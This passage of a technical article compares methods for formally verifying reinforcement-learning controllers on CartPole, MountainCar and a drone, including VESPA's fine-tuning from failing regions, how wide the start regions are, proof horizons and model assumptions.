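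But for two of the six policies, including the one that failed from 12 of 10^8 sampled starts, the researchers found actual episodes that failed before step 200. They also verified 21 trees trained with VIPER, an older method that trains a tree to imitate a neural network, and found actual failures for 20 of them. All these failures began inside CartPole's narrow default range, so an unusually hard test did not cause them.

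The significance of a failure rate of 12 in 10^8 depends on the start states in deployment. If they follow the same uniform distribution, a controller that takes over 100,000 times a year would fail about once in 80 years. If another controller tends to hand over near the failing states, the rate could be far higher. König and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for safety-critical systems. This seems too strict when the start-state distribution is stable and well measured, but few operators can measure it precisely enough to rule out that starts cluster in such a small set.

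The number of steps a proof covers also matters. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, used several approximations to verify a CartPole policy, and according to König and colleagues the verification covered ten steps. All six of König and colleagues' own policies pass a ten-step check. Ten steps last 0.2 seconds at the 0.02-second control period that Schilling and colleagues use for CartPole.

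### Fine-tuning from the verifier's failing regions

König and colleagues compared VESPA's fine-tuning with a baseline. VESPA starts half of its fine-tuning episodes in regions traced back from failures, while the baseline drew all its starts from the usual distribution. Both used the same rewards, random seeds and rule for accepting a new policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the training starts, which the reactor study could not do.

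| | Before fine-tuning | Starts from failing regions | Usual starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: mean share of start region with a proof | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| CartPole: mean number of proved steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The MountainCar result is suggestive but not conclusive. Both methods reached a full proof in 42 of the 60 matched pairs of runs. Of the pairs where only one method did, the one using the failing regions succeeded in 11 and the one using the usual starts in four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The runs are also not fully independent, because they began from only six distinct policies. The final difference in coverage of the start region is only 0.4 percentage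 points, but it produces seven more successful runs because a run succeeds only if the proof covers the entire region.

The CartPole evidence is stronger. After three rounds of fine-tuning, training from the failing regions gave more steps proved safe than training from the usual starts in 26 of 48 pairs, and fewer in five. It reached an average of 85 steps after two rounds, while training from the usual starts took ten. The final averages are harder to compare because verification ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with failing regions and in 26 of the baseline runs, so only a minimum number of safe steps is known for those runs.

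CartPole's mean return dropped to 423 out of 500, which implies that at least 15% of the test episodes ended in failure. The researchers suggest that the return likely dropped because fine-tuning episodes stopped at step 200, whereas the return counts 500 steps. A policy can thus be proven safe for more steps from its start region and still fail often after those steps.

VESPA also used failing regions differently in the two tasks. In MountainCar, it traced failures back to the start of the episode, so fine-tuning concentrated on difficult parts of the usual start region without adding new start states. In CartPole, it went back only ten steps, which widened the training distribution because many episodes could begin in states that the policy normally reaches later.

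### The start region of a proof

A proof covers the start region its author chose. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) makes this choice explicit for MountainCar by including the two ends of the start interval as parameters of the property to be verified. An earlier tool, *Verisig* (2018), verified MountainCar separately for different subsets of the start conditions.

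MountainCar draws the car's starting position from −0.6 to −0.4, an interval of length 0.2. The start ranges in *POLAR* (2021) and in the work by Schilling and colleagues confirm the 15–30% figure that König and colleagues give for related MountainCar proofs.

| Proof | Start positions | Share of the environment's range | Goal | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *POLAR* | −0.53 to −0.50 | 15% | Position 0.2, moving forward | 150 |
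| Schilling and colleagues | −0.505 to −0.445 | 30% | Top of the hill | 200 |
| König and colleagues | −0.6 to −0.4 | 100% | Position 0.45 | 200 |

Besides the start range, the papers differ in their goals, step limits and the policies they verify. The goal in *POLAR* is closer than the position of 0.45 that VESPA requires, but its step limit is also shorter. The shares therefore show how much of the usual start region each proof covers, but they can't be used to rank the methods.

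Even the full range includes only states where the car is at rest, so in a plot of position against speed, the start region is a line. If another controller handed over a moving car, none of these three proofs would apply directly unless the verified sets already contained the car's state.

Verification takes longer for wider start regions, which encourages researchers to keep them narrow. *POLAR* includes a drone with 12 state variables. With the most precise settings, verification took 270 seconds when the start ranges extended 0.05 on either side of zero, 396 seconds at 0.2, and 1,271 seconds at 0.4. At 0.4, 11 of the 12 settings tested gave no verdict. These ranges apply only to the drone's position and velocity. Its three angles and three rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the proof does not cover a drone that is tilted or turning when the controller takes over.

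A proof that covers only a small start region can still be useful if something checks or enforces that the system starts there. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), a MountainCar proof holds only for certain combinations of start position and sensor noise, and for a stated model of the hill. The car may fail if either assumption is false, so the paper's method monitors both while the system runs. An interlock could similarly check the start state and block handover to the controller if that state is outside the verified region.

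### Model, horizon and dimension

A proof applies to the equations in the verifier. König and colleagues need to know how the system moves from each state to the next, and their proofs assume no random disturbances. They round every calculated range outwards so that small arithmetic errors cannot make an unsafe policy appear safe, but this does not protect against a wrong friction coefficient. For a real car, the evaluator would have to include the range of possible braking strengths in the calculation, which makes the sets grow faster, and then test whether the real brakes stay in that range.

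Most of these proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps. The proof for the 12-variable drone covers 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, or five seconds in total. If the calculation stops finding new states, the calculated set is invariant under that policy and the proof holds forever. Schilling and colleagues used this to prove that a tree with two comparisons always keeps CartPole's pole angle within a limit.

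This proof has no time limit, but it covers only the pole's angle and its rate of change. The cart's position does not affect the tree's decisions, so the pole can stay upright while the cart runs off the end of its track. VESPA's CartPole condition limits both the pole's angle and the cart's position, so it is harder to prove, even for 200 steps.

Verification gets harder as the number of state variables and the size of the policy grow. König and colleagues used only two tasks, with two and four state variables, and ran out of memory on the second. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a CartPole policy that has to swing the pole up from a hanging start. For start states like these, an evaluator has to rely on stratified tests and directed search, and should report the resulting bounds separately from the region covered by a proof.
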